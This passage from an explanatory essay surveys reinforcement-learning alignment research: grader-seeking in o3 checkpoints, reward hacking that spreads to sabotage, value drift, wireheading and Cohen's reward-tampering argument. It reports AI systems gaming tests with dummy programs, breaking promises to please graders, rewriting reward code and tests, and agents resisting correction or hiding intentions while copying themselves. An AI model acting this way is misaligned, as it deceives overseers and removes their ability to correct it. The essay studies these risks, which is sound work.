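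The example is imperfect because addiction often leads to years of misery, so an agent with a long horizon might refuse the drug to maximize its total reward. But people who refuse have usually felt neither the pleasure nor the misery. They are acting on learned estimates, and because they refuse, experience with the drug never revises those estimates.

We tend to admire this refusal because we share the point of view of the person refusing. But for the designer of the reward function, it means the agent has found a way to keep values the designer did not choose. Continued learning therefore protects against the CoinRun failure only if the agent doesn't mind what it will learn.

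### When reward itself becomes the goal

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner was writing mainly about agents that act from a trained policy, and thought that in other designs, whether reward is the target probably depends mainly on how much of the computation is search at the moment of choice. A planner that runs the reward code on imagined futures, as LeCun's design would with its intrinsic cost, does choose plans for their predicted reward.

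Most planners would rely on a learned critic (a value function), so they would pursue reward only as well as the critic estimates it. Byrnes expects long training to close that gap. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a learning process that keeps improving the critic's predictions of reward, including any errors in the reward function. On his account, Turner may be right about an agent early in its training but increasingly wrong about it later.

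Language models raise another difficulty because they learn about rewards, graders and RL from text before they receive their first reward, whereas Turner's robot learned about trash before it learned about any button. They can therefore produce thoughts about pleasing a grader early in training, and rewards can strengthen those thoughts. Turner later acknowledged that he had missed this in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce an agent that puts its reward signal ahead of its task.

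*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to ask when such thoughts would take over. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that tackle the task directly. Suppose p is the share that involve the grader, and q_R and q_D are the success rates of the two kinds. The core of the model resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types:

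dp/dt = k·p(1 − p)(q_R − q_D)

Reasoning about the grader becomes more common as long as it works better than approaching the task directly, at a rate set by k. If the agent starts by reasoning about the grader in only one attempt in a thousand, the odds of it doing so must grow about a thousandfold to reach half of all attempts. Meanwhile, the agent mostly practices the direct approach. If the direct approach starts to work equally well before then, reasoning about the grader loses its advantage and stops spreading.

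Training on many kinds of task can favor reward-seeking, because practice at reasoning about graders can help with all of them, while a trick for one task may be useless for the next. In the simulations, more variety made reward-seeking more likely, though it took more variety for reward-seeking to become dominant when it was rarer at the start. This conflicts with the CoinRun result, where more variety corrected the agent's mistaken goal. As tasks vary more, fewer things accompany every success, so an agent is less likely to mistake a wall for its goal, but the approval of whatever assigns the reward still accompanies every success.

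The model assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt at the same task, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. It also doesn't model whether behavior is good or bad. In the comments, its author agreed that an assistant suggesting helpful exercise could be a reward-seeker, and that an assistant that forces its user to exercise might never think about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, and that these carry different risks.

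In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. A model that obeys its grader usually acts like one that serves its users, so to tell these apart, the team changed what the models believed about graders. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse.

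The groups' preferences had to conflict, because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style of code may reasonably conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which group each version was trying to please.

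In one test, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Point in o3's training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but broke it about as often as before the documents when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected to earn reward. Across 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models' average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while their preferences between the other parties changed little.

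These results don't quite contradict Turner. He asked whether an agent would choose reward over the task if it could have only one, and in the promise test the model got both by lying. But a habit of finishing tasks would not explain why the model's behavior changed so much with what it believed about the grader. The results also come from copies without safety training, mostly on coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

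Premise 2 can therefore fail in two opposite ways. An agent may come to want something that happened to accompany reward, as in CoinRun, or it may come to want the grader's approval. With a perfect reward function, an approval-seeking agent would behave perfectly in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that nobody knows what it would do without a grader present.

### Gaming that spread to other misconduct

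An agent trained on a flawed reward may learn more than how to exploit the flaw. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to game coding tasks used in Anthropic's training went on to misbehave elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizes the misbehavior as pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious actors and carrying out sabotage. The models had gamed the coding tasks with modest tricks, such as ending the program before its tests could fail or returning an object that counted as equal to any correct answer.

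Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming that caused the trouble, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. For inoculation prompting, developers changed the instructions the model received during training to allow or even request the gaming. The same tricks still earned the same reward, but the model misbehaved less elsewhere.

The update formula helps explain how this is possible. Training adjusts the probability of an action in a situation, π(a | s), and for a language model the situation includes its instructions. If the instructions permit gaming, a model that games its tests is complying with them. If they don't, the same action is cheating, which appears in human writing alongside many other kinds of bad behavior. Rewarding the action may then also strengthen the character traits associated with cheating.

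Two training runs can have the same reward function, the same tasks and much the same successful tricks, yet produce models with different values because of a few words that don't affect the score. So the reward function alone doesn't determine what a model comes to want, which is a serious problem for the strong version of the claim that reward-function design is the central alignment problem.

The explanation does not require a wrong reward, though a defender could fairly point out that the reward was wrong in both runs and that the strong version concerns the right one. Suppose a model answers honestly and is rewarded correctly. It may have been trying to tell the truth or to satisfy the grader, and the reward is the same either way. Which of these motives the reward strengthens depends on how the model understood the task.

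The weak version still holds, though designers now have a second way to shape values that takes little effort. This method may not be available for agents that learn from experience. An agent that had never learned from human text would have no reason to associate a rigged test with sabotage, so the misconduct might not spread. The agent would also lack the understanding that makes a few words of permission effective.

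Attempts to reproduce the spread outside Anthropic have had mixed results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming contests with the same weaknesses. Some models learned about the tricks from their instructions, which also told them not to use them. Others learned from about 70,000 invented documents. Gaming was common, but wider misconduct was patchy. These are the results for the models that learned to game from documents alone, with two runs for each size of the open model Olmo:

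| Run | Average over six misconduct tests | Disrupted a monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Much of the misconduct came from one test. In the worst run, the misconduct score averaged only 2.4 percent across the other five. For two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any RL, so not all of the misconduct came from reward.

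Golechha and colleagues also penalized models for straying far from their original behavior. These models still gamed the tests, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt, and they showed less misconduct elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized the tricks without thinking much about them. If so, the spread of misconduct from gaming tests to other behavior depends on a model representing what it does as cheating.

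Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, without the documents, using RL on a wide range of coding tasks with different weaknesses that allowed cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once found that it could replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in some unfamiliar settings, but their scores on tests of wider misconduct stayed close to zero.

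Yudelson and Ivanov then reversed the inoculation to try to make gaming spread into wider misconduct. Partway through training, they added instructions that forbade gaming in the strongest terms and called it the mark of a misaligned model. Gaming dropped briefly and then recovered, but wider misconduct still did not appear. The models never mentioned the new instructions in their reasoning. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks without any general change of character, and that the invented documents in earlier experiments may have taught models to associate gaming with bad AI. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too weak.

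Misconduct does spread, but far from automatically, and the evidence for reframing is strongest in the setting where MacDiarmid and colleagues found it. Even there, a good result may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it.

### Values that keep changing

An agent that learns throughout its life, as Oak Lab's would, has no finished version to test. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that a model with a training cutoff first learns from feedback and later acts on what it has learned, while a continual learner does both at once. Value drift is the change in an agent's learned values after its designers last checked them.

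It needs no malice or malfunction. Suppose the fitness assistant passes its safety test. It values a day of honest coaching at 17, which is the reward such a day earns, and a day with the tracker on a shaking machine at 5, because it has no experience of that. Then the user accidentally leaves the tracker on a vibrating machine at work, and the day's reward is 80. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, the values change like this:

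| | Value of honest coaching | Value of a shaken tracker |
|---|---|---|
| At the safety test | 17 | 5 |
| After one accident | 17 | 12.5 |
| After two accidents | 17 | 19.25 |

After two lucky accidents, the assistant prefers the shaken tracker. Every update was correct according to the reward function, and nobody changed the code. The safety test was accurate when it was run, but it could not show how the accidents would change the assistant's preferences.

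Learning about the world can change an agent's aims even without an unexpected reward. Byrnes expects powerful agents to keep forming new ideas and building on them, which gives them options that did not exist when they were tested. He writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that an agent with good intentions at one moment becomes a different agent as it runs. For example, an assistant that values "keeping the user healthy" might later learn enough medicine to split that idea into several, and its old value may not transfer to the right one.

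In o3, the difference in promise-breaking grew from 16 points in an early copy to 78 points in a late copy from the same training run. Højmark and colleagues found an even stronger tendency in a version of GPT-OSS 120b trained to game its tasks, where the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders during training without writing that reasoning down. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

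Smaller experiments suggest that drift doesn't always go in one direction. One of Golechha and colleagues' models learned to game its tests and later stopped. A small model trained with the loopholes closed also moved slightly toward misconduct, so ordinary RL can change values unintentionally. In Yudelson and Ivanov's work, GPT-OSS became steadily more inclined to cheat on a test it had never trained on, by using more processors than allowed to speed up a calculation.

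In all these cases, the researchers chose the tasks and could compare saved copies. An agent of the kind Sutton describes would learn from whatever it encountered, which would depend partly on its own actions. Measuring its drift would require repeated tests, and each result would start to go out of date as soon as the agent resumed learning.

### When to stop updating

One response is to stop the agent's desires from changing. Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what you want, but trying an activity and enjoying it gives you a new desire. Designers might be able to switch off or limit the process that updates an agent's desires while letting it keep learning facts, without which it would soon be useless.

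This leads to a dilemma he calls under-sculpting and over-sculpting. If the updates stop early, the agent keeps crude values, which may lead it to pursue the wrong goal in new situations, as happened with the CoinRun agents. If the updates continue, the agent's values fit the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. Stopping the fitness assistant's updates after the first accident would keep it from coming to prefer a shaken tracker. But if its user later developed a bad knee, the assistant would learn that long walks hurt the user and still value them as much as before.

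The dilemma would be much smaller if the reward function were perfect. Designers could leave the updates running, and premise 2 would become closer to true over time, apart from irreversible actions and experiences the agent avoided. But continued updates make the agent worse if the reward is flawed. Whether successful training is good therefore depends on premise 3, so the strong version of the claim can't treat premise 2 as a separate technical detail.

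Byrnes doubts that designers could keep an agent from learning loopholes by stopping training early, a standard way to keep machine-learning models from memorizing noise. That would work only if the agent learned what the designers meant before it learned the loopholes. But "don't mislead people" may be no simpler to learn than "don't get caught misleading people," and he expects an agent to learn the second first, because people react when they catch it misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong value.

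Byrnes therefore considers more selective methods. Designers could look inside a trained agent for a concept such as "human flourishing," attach a very strong value to it, and prevent any other desire from growing as strong. Some updating could continue as long as it stayed weak. Byrnes thinks this need not make the agent much less capable, since a good planner can find ways to get what it wants without acquiring new wants. This argument seems less convincing for Silver and Sutton's agents, which are supposed to discover from results what is worth doing.

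An agent might also protect its values on its own, by avoiding certain experiences or editing its own code. Byrnes considers this a strong default for any agent that cares about the distant future. He compares such an agent to someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament, who would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people sometimes welcome changes in what they want. Whether it is good depends on which values the agent has when it starts protecting them, and that may depend on the order of its experiences or even on its random initial settings.

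The harder problem is how frozen values apply in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent values human flourishing and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so might fit some of what we mean by flourishing and violate the rest. A person would think about it and consult their own reactions. Byrnes argues that "flourishing" seems clear to us only because it is close to a synonym for "good," so we bring our whole moral sense to each new case. An agent with only the stored concept would lack that moral sense.

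This kind of extension has had some success in a small setting. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without further information about reward. It turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. But a coin has a definite location, and a designer can check whether the agent reached it.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Claude already reasons well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from its training text and from the principles Anthropic trained it on. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection. He thinks even strange science-fiction cases are familiar to a language model, because people have written so much about them, and that the future will contain things as foreign to today's writing as our world would be to an ancient Egyptian. The objection is weaker for agents that don't start from human text, because they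 would lack the intuitions the commenter had in mind.

Researchers disagree about how badly an agent with frozen values would go wrong. Some expect it to make philosophical mistakes, or to produce a good future that falls short of what was possible. Others expect human extinction. Byrnes leans toward expecting the more blatant failures, because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would dispel. He admits he has no crisp argument for this.

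## Wireheading and tampering with the reward

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats quickly became addicted, even forgetting to eat and sleep, and that people with electrodes in their brains have sometimes shown similar effects. AI researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is supposed to measure.

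The rats' innate rewards for food and rest were sound, but the current bypassed them. An AI's reward function is also a physical thing, a program on a computer in the same world the agent acts on. The five premises behind the strong version of the claim leave this out and presuppose that the reward function will keep running as its designers wrote it.

Reward tampering is any interference by an agent with the process that computes its reward. It can take four forms:

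| What the agent does | In the fitness assistant | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds the sensors false input | Attaches the tracker to a paint shaker | A self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to have arrived |
| Rewrites the reward code | Makes each step count a thousand times | An agent installs its own update in place of the manufacturer's |
| Seizes the channel that delivers the number | Writes the highest score straight into the memory its learning program reads | The rats' electrode |
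| Works on the people behind the reward | Pressures the user into reporting satisfaction | An agent avoids the person who would correct its reward |

The boat that circled its lagoon did none of these things, because it earned real points without changing the rules. Everitt and colleagues treat false input as one problem and the other three forms as another, because a remedy for one may not help with the other.

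Unlike the agents in most of the theory, the rats didn't plan to take over their reward. Experimenters installed the wire, the rats happened to press the lever, and ordinary learning led them to keep pressing it. A planning agent might see the advantage of such a lever before ever pressing one.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves. They imagined a delusion box that every observation passes through on its way from the world to the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. The agents are idealized planners that consider every environment a computer program could describe, which no real machine could do.

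An RL agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and it doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

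P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will turn to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, while one that averages 0.9 may wait until it is about 91 percent sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box too. An agent with a fixed goal, defined by what it observes, would show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent built to predict its observations correctly would show itself something predictable. Both would have to stop observing the real world, whereas the RL agent can change only its reward and observe everything else as before.

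Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because output it wrote itself can't teach it about the outside world. This lends some support to Sutton's idea of rewarding an agent for understanding its environment. But curiosity alone would not make an agent look after a patient, and if a designer adds a second reward for that, the agent could fake that reward.

Daniel Dewey suggested a different solution the same year in *Learning What to Value*. His agent considers many possible goals instead of treating the reward signal as its goal. It uses its observations as evidence about which goal is right, and chooses the action with the best average result across all the goals, weighted by probability.

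The fitness assistant's choice depends heavily on those probabilities. Honest coaching scores 17 whether the goal is steps walked or steps recorded. The paint shaker scores 13 if the goal is steps walked and 80 if it is steps recorded. If q is the probability that recorded steps are the true goal, the shaker's expected score is 13 + 67q, which exceeds 17 once q passes 6 percent. An assistant that is 90 percent sure its user cares about real walking would still choose the shaker. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent of this type never observes the true goal, so it can't learn from data alone what a person's feedback implies about that goal. A designer has to specify the connection and may get it wrong.

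### Judging the future by the present reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects, connecting the agent's decisions, its rewards, and other variables. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In a diagram of an ordinary RL agent, one chain runs from an action to the state of the world and on to the reward, as the designer intended. Another runs from the action to the reward function and then to the reward. If designers can remove this second chain, the agent has no reason to tamper with the reward function, though the chain's presence doesn't prove that the agent will tamper.

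Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a way to do this in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent choosing at time k tries to maximize

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

where S is the state of the world and Θ is the version of the reward function in force at each step. Schmidhuber's agent uses today's version throughout:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

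If the fitness assistant changed its reward code to make each step count a thousand times as much, a day with eight hours of sleep and 5,000 steps would score 5,008. But an assistant of Schmidhuber's kind evaluates the change with its present reward function, which gives that day 13 and a day of honest coaching 17, so it gains nothing by changing the code.

This remedy has an awkward consequence, which Everitt and colleagues demonstrate in a small grid world. The designer wants the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. Different agents behave as follows:

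| Agent | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present reward and ignores future changes | Passes the user and leaves the tiles alone | Diamonds |
| Learns the true goal from the user | Goes straight to the user | Diamonds |

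The rock collector doesn't tamper with its reward code, but it resists correction because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which is a bad result by its present reward. The fitness assistant would have the same reason to keep its exhausted user from quadrupling the weight on sleep, since the night walks score 18 under its present reward and the old routine scores 13. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on this kind of correction.

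An agent that plans as though its current reward function will never change has no reason to resist correction, because it ignores how a correction would change its later behavior. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common learning algorithms may differ in whether they produce such agents. SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually takes, may produce agents that account for future changes to their reward function, while Q-learning, which learns from the best available action, may produce agents that ignore them.

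Even then, the guarantee requires that a change in the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if people or other machines can inspect the function, because the agent might then rewrite it to persuade them that it is cooperative.

### When the sensors lie

Using the present reward function doesn't prevent false input. When the shaken tracker reports 72,000 steps, the assistant's present function still awards 80 points. Isolating or encrypting the sensors would help for a while, but Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most defenses.

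Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors report. An assistant that has attached the tracker to a shaker knows that its user has not been walking. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their grid world, in which the agent can put fake pictures of diamonds over its camera. The real diamonds still affect what the agent will see if the pictures come off, so a good model of the world includes their locations, and the reward function can use that model.

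This requires an accurate model, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges, but an agent without one will have simpler problems. It may harm itself by mistake, like a person who tries to dry their hair with a pistol they believe is a hair dryer. More seriously, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can get reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets. LeCun's robot, which was supposed to find human pain unpleasant, had the same problem.

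Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combination of these designs would leave an agent with no reason to tamper, under stated assumptions that may not fully hold in practice. They leave turning the designs into practical algorithms to later work. An agent that didn't tamper would still need a good reward function.

### A number seen through a camera

The best-known argument that advanced agents will tamper with their reward comes from *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Cohen explains it in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. The box solves the whole problem of reward design, but Cohen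 argues that the agent would still go wrong.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The argument then relies on six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when uncertain and understands the value of information.
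3. It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing them costs little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. If the last two also hold, it takes control of the camera and makes sure nobody can ever take it back. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion as an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

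Critics have mainly attacked the first assumption. An agent can work out where its reward comes from without wanting the reward, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what it is supposed to achieve, and it is hard to see how it could score far higher than any person without trying to. But a player can use the score for guidance and have no interest in points gained by cheating. The argument therefore depends on a claim that is not explicit in its first assumption, that the agent will adopt as its goal whatever turns out to control the signal. Otherwise, an agent that cares about the world could discover how the camera works and keep trying to improve the world.

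Cohen accepts that the third assumption can fail. For a program that plays chess, the hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than one involving the earth, a computer and people who could intervene, so the program would never test the second. A general agent needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Designers might try covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the data would then also fit the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether many such steps could make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider.

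Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a 10 percent chance, testing it means giving up 1 unit of reward, and control of the camera would bring an extra 0.5 units a day. The expected benefit of the test is 50 units over a thousand days, far more than the agent gives up, but 0.25 units over five days. This is an argument for agents with short horizons, though Cohen warns that an agent rewarded for the next hour might find a way to stop the clock.

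Cohen's interviewers questioned the last two assumptions by pointing out that large groups of capable people have tried to take over the world and failed. They also suggested using several advanced agents to keep one another in check. Cohen answered that these would all be the same kind of agent, so one could offer the others maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. His reply is strong if the agents do seek reward, which is the same disputed step that the rest of his argument relies on.

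Cohen has designed agents for which some of the assumptions fail. One works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize only the rewards it gets before the door opens. Another is pessimistic. It considers many plausible explanations of what it has observed and judges each plan by the one under which the plan would turn out worst, so it avoids anything radically new. Both designs give up some of what Silver and Sutton want. The first can help the world only through what the operator learns, and the second will be slow to try an unfamiliar treatment.

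### Whether a wireheading agent is harmless

A wireheading AI that stumbles on its reward channel, and has learned nothing about being switched off, will probably just become useless and be switched off by its owner. Like a rat that presses a lever until it collapses, it is a danger mainly to itself. This outcome is much less likely for an agent that plans ahead.

In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code. An RL agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so only a change to the agent itself can lower its reward. In the special case they analyze, the RL agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

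The horizon again makes a large difference. Suppose the fitness assistant can earn 17 a day by honest coaching or 100 a day by writing the number itself, and that its owner will notice and shut it down after one day. With γ = 0.5, honest coaching is worth 17/(1 − 0.5) = 34 in total, so the assistant takes the 100 and is soon gone. With γ = 0.99, honest coaching is worth 1,700, and the assistant leaves its reward alone. But if it could prevent the shutdown, tampering would be worth 10,000. It pays to try once the chance of success, p, satisfies

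10,000p + 100(1 − p) > 1,700

which works out at about 16 percent. A short-sighted agent therefore tampers early, where people can see it, and a far-sighted one behaves well until it has a fair chance of keeping control.

Cohen makes the same point about an agent that hacks its own memory. No accurate model of the world would predict lasting reward from the hack alone, because people would shut the agent down, so the agent would also need to secure the computer. He also argues that the agent would never be satisfied with its defenses. If more energy and equipment would reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps by deflecting a comet, an agent that cares only about reward has no reason to leave that energy to anyone else.

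This last step is more speculative, because trying to seize power is risky and an agent that wants to protect its supply of reward might be better off hiding or making a deal. Ring and Orseau mention both possibilities, along with eliminating threats, when they discuss how an agent might make itself safe. Its choice would depend on how strong it is compared with the people who might stop it.

### Whether learned values offer protection

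All these calculations assume an agent that chooses plans by the reward they will actually bring. Most agents in Silver and Sutton's proposal would instead use a learned value function, which offers some protection. Before its two lucky accidents, for example, the fitness assistant would have rejected the plan of shaking the tracker.

The protection lasts only while the agent doesn't know what tampering would bring. *Reward Function Design* treats wireheading as a special case of over-sculpting, so stopping the agent's updates would help here too, with the same drawbacks.

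An agent that rejects wireheading because of its learned values still has a motive to tamper with its reward function. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes compares a recovering addict who takes naltrexone to an agent that edits its reward function to match its values. Turner's trash-collecting robot might not care about reward, but whoever controls the reward button can change what the robot cares about. If the robot understands this, it has a reason to take the button from its trainer. The designer would then lose control of the reward, as with a wireheading agent.

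An agent with learned values therefore resists both wireheading and correction, because it judges any change to itself by the values it already has. If those values are slightly wrong, the agent will defend the error, as the rock collector did when it avoided its user. An agent that ignored future changes to its values would escape this dilemma, but it would have difficulty planning years ahead because it couldn't account for its own future behavior.

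### Models that altered their own scoring

Researchers have seen language models interfere with their own scoring. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in well under 1 percent of attempts, and occasionally also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. Further training against the simpler kinds of gaming made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. The tasks were artificial and the model was weak by today's standards, so the experiment mainly showed that a model trained on simpler kinds of gaming can go on to tamper with its reward code without being trained to do so.

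More capable models have since done similar things in ordinary programming work. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 sometimes interfered with the code that timed or scored its programs. When GPT-OSS used a dummy program in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, it was in effect feeding a sensor false input. Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders without writing it down, which suggests that models can also take their scoring into account without readers of their output noticing.

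These cases support Cohen's first assumption, at least in the sense that models can work out where a score comes from and how to change it. They don't establish why the models change it. A model that rewrites a test may be pursuing the reward itself, or it may have learned that tasks end well when the test passes. None of these models tried to secure a lasting supply of reward, but each was working on a task with a definite end, so it had little to gain from doing so.

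Developers can train away the tampering they catch. Byrnes expects them to do this with early warning signs and then congratulate themselves on solving the problem, though a far-sighted agent might only be waiting for a better chance to tamper.

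## Correcting the reward as the agent learns

Under Premise 4, designers can start with the wrong reward as long as they can fix it before it does lasting damage. Silver and Sutton base much of their case for safety on this ability to correct the reward. In their plan, the reward function keeps changing in response to users' reports of satisfaction.

Silver described a fuller version on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The system's overall goal would be to support human well-being. It would understand people's signals of distress and happiness, and if it made so many paperclips that people became upset, it would start optimizing a different combination of measurements. Silver thought this might make such systems safer than today's, but he didn't claim to have the answers and said an enormous amount of research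 remained.

People also correct the incentives they give one another. A company that pays its sales staff per contract may find them signing up customers who can't pay, and then change the bonus. But most salespeople would not threaten a customer's family even if the bonus rewarded it, because they care about other things too. An agent whose motives all come from its reward function has no such restraint before people notice that the function is wrong.

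### Whether any setting is safe

Byrnes doubts that correction can produce a good reward. In his example, pressing a "good" or "bad" button sets the weights on a hundred measurements. He calls the possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he expects every one to be dangerous. The fitness assistant had this problem with only two measurements, since the paint shaker earned more reward than honest coaching whenever steps had a positive weight.

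Byrnes admits that he may have misread the proposal, and his reading may be too narrow. Silver and Sutton's reward network receives all of the agent's interactions with its user and the environment as input, so it could do more than weigh a fixed list of measurements. With access to a camera, it might learn to give no credit for a shaken tracker. But someone first has to notice the shaker and complain, and the network learns from that complaint only about shakers and whatever it treats as similar. The agent can then attach the tracker to a dog. He cites a 2016 essay that named this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". He thinks that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it.

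The user's feedback is a bigger problem because nothing else in the scheme can correct it. If the top-level goal is to get more happiness signals and fewer distress signals, an agent can succeed by pressuring people into sending the right signals, or by changing people so that they send them.

A series of flawed rewards can still guide a weak agent quite well, because the agent makes only modest gains on each one before the next correction, much as a driver stays on the road by constantly correcting small errors. The safety of correcting rewards this way therefore depends on whether people notice flaws faster than the agent exploits them, and whether the agent lets people fix them.

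### An agent that expects to be corrected

Developers now train an agent, watch it and fix what went wrong, a cycle Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". For the boat that circled its lagoon, they could add rewards for passing waypoints or remove the targets. Byrnes thinks this approach is great for now and will remain so for a while.

Byrnes expects this correction to fail once agents can plan around it, as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. An agent might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself outside its developers' control. He compares developers who sell such agents in the meantime to slave owners, who could profit for years from people who would have revolted given the chance.

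This argument applies only to an agent that wants something its programmers would object to and also wants to protect its present aims. Everitt and colleagues' rock collector avoided its user because it foresaw being corrected, while an agent that ignored future changes to its reward let the correction happen. Silver and Sutton's agents would probably resemble the rock collector, because they are supposed to plan over months or years with a model of the world, and a good model would include the agent's own retraining.

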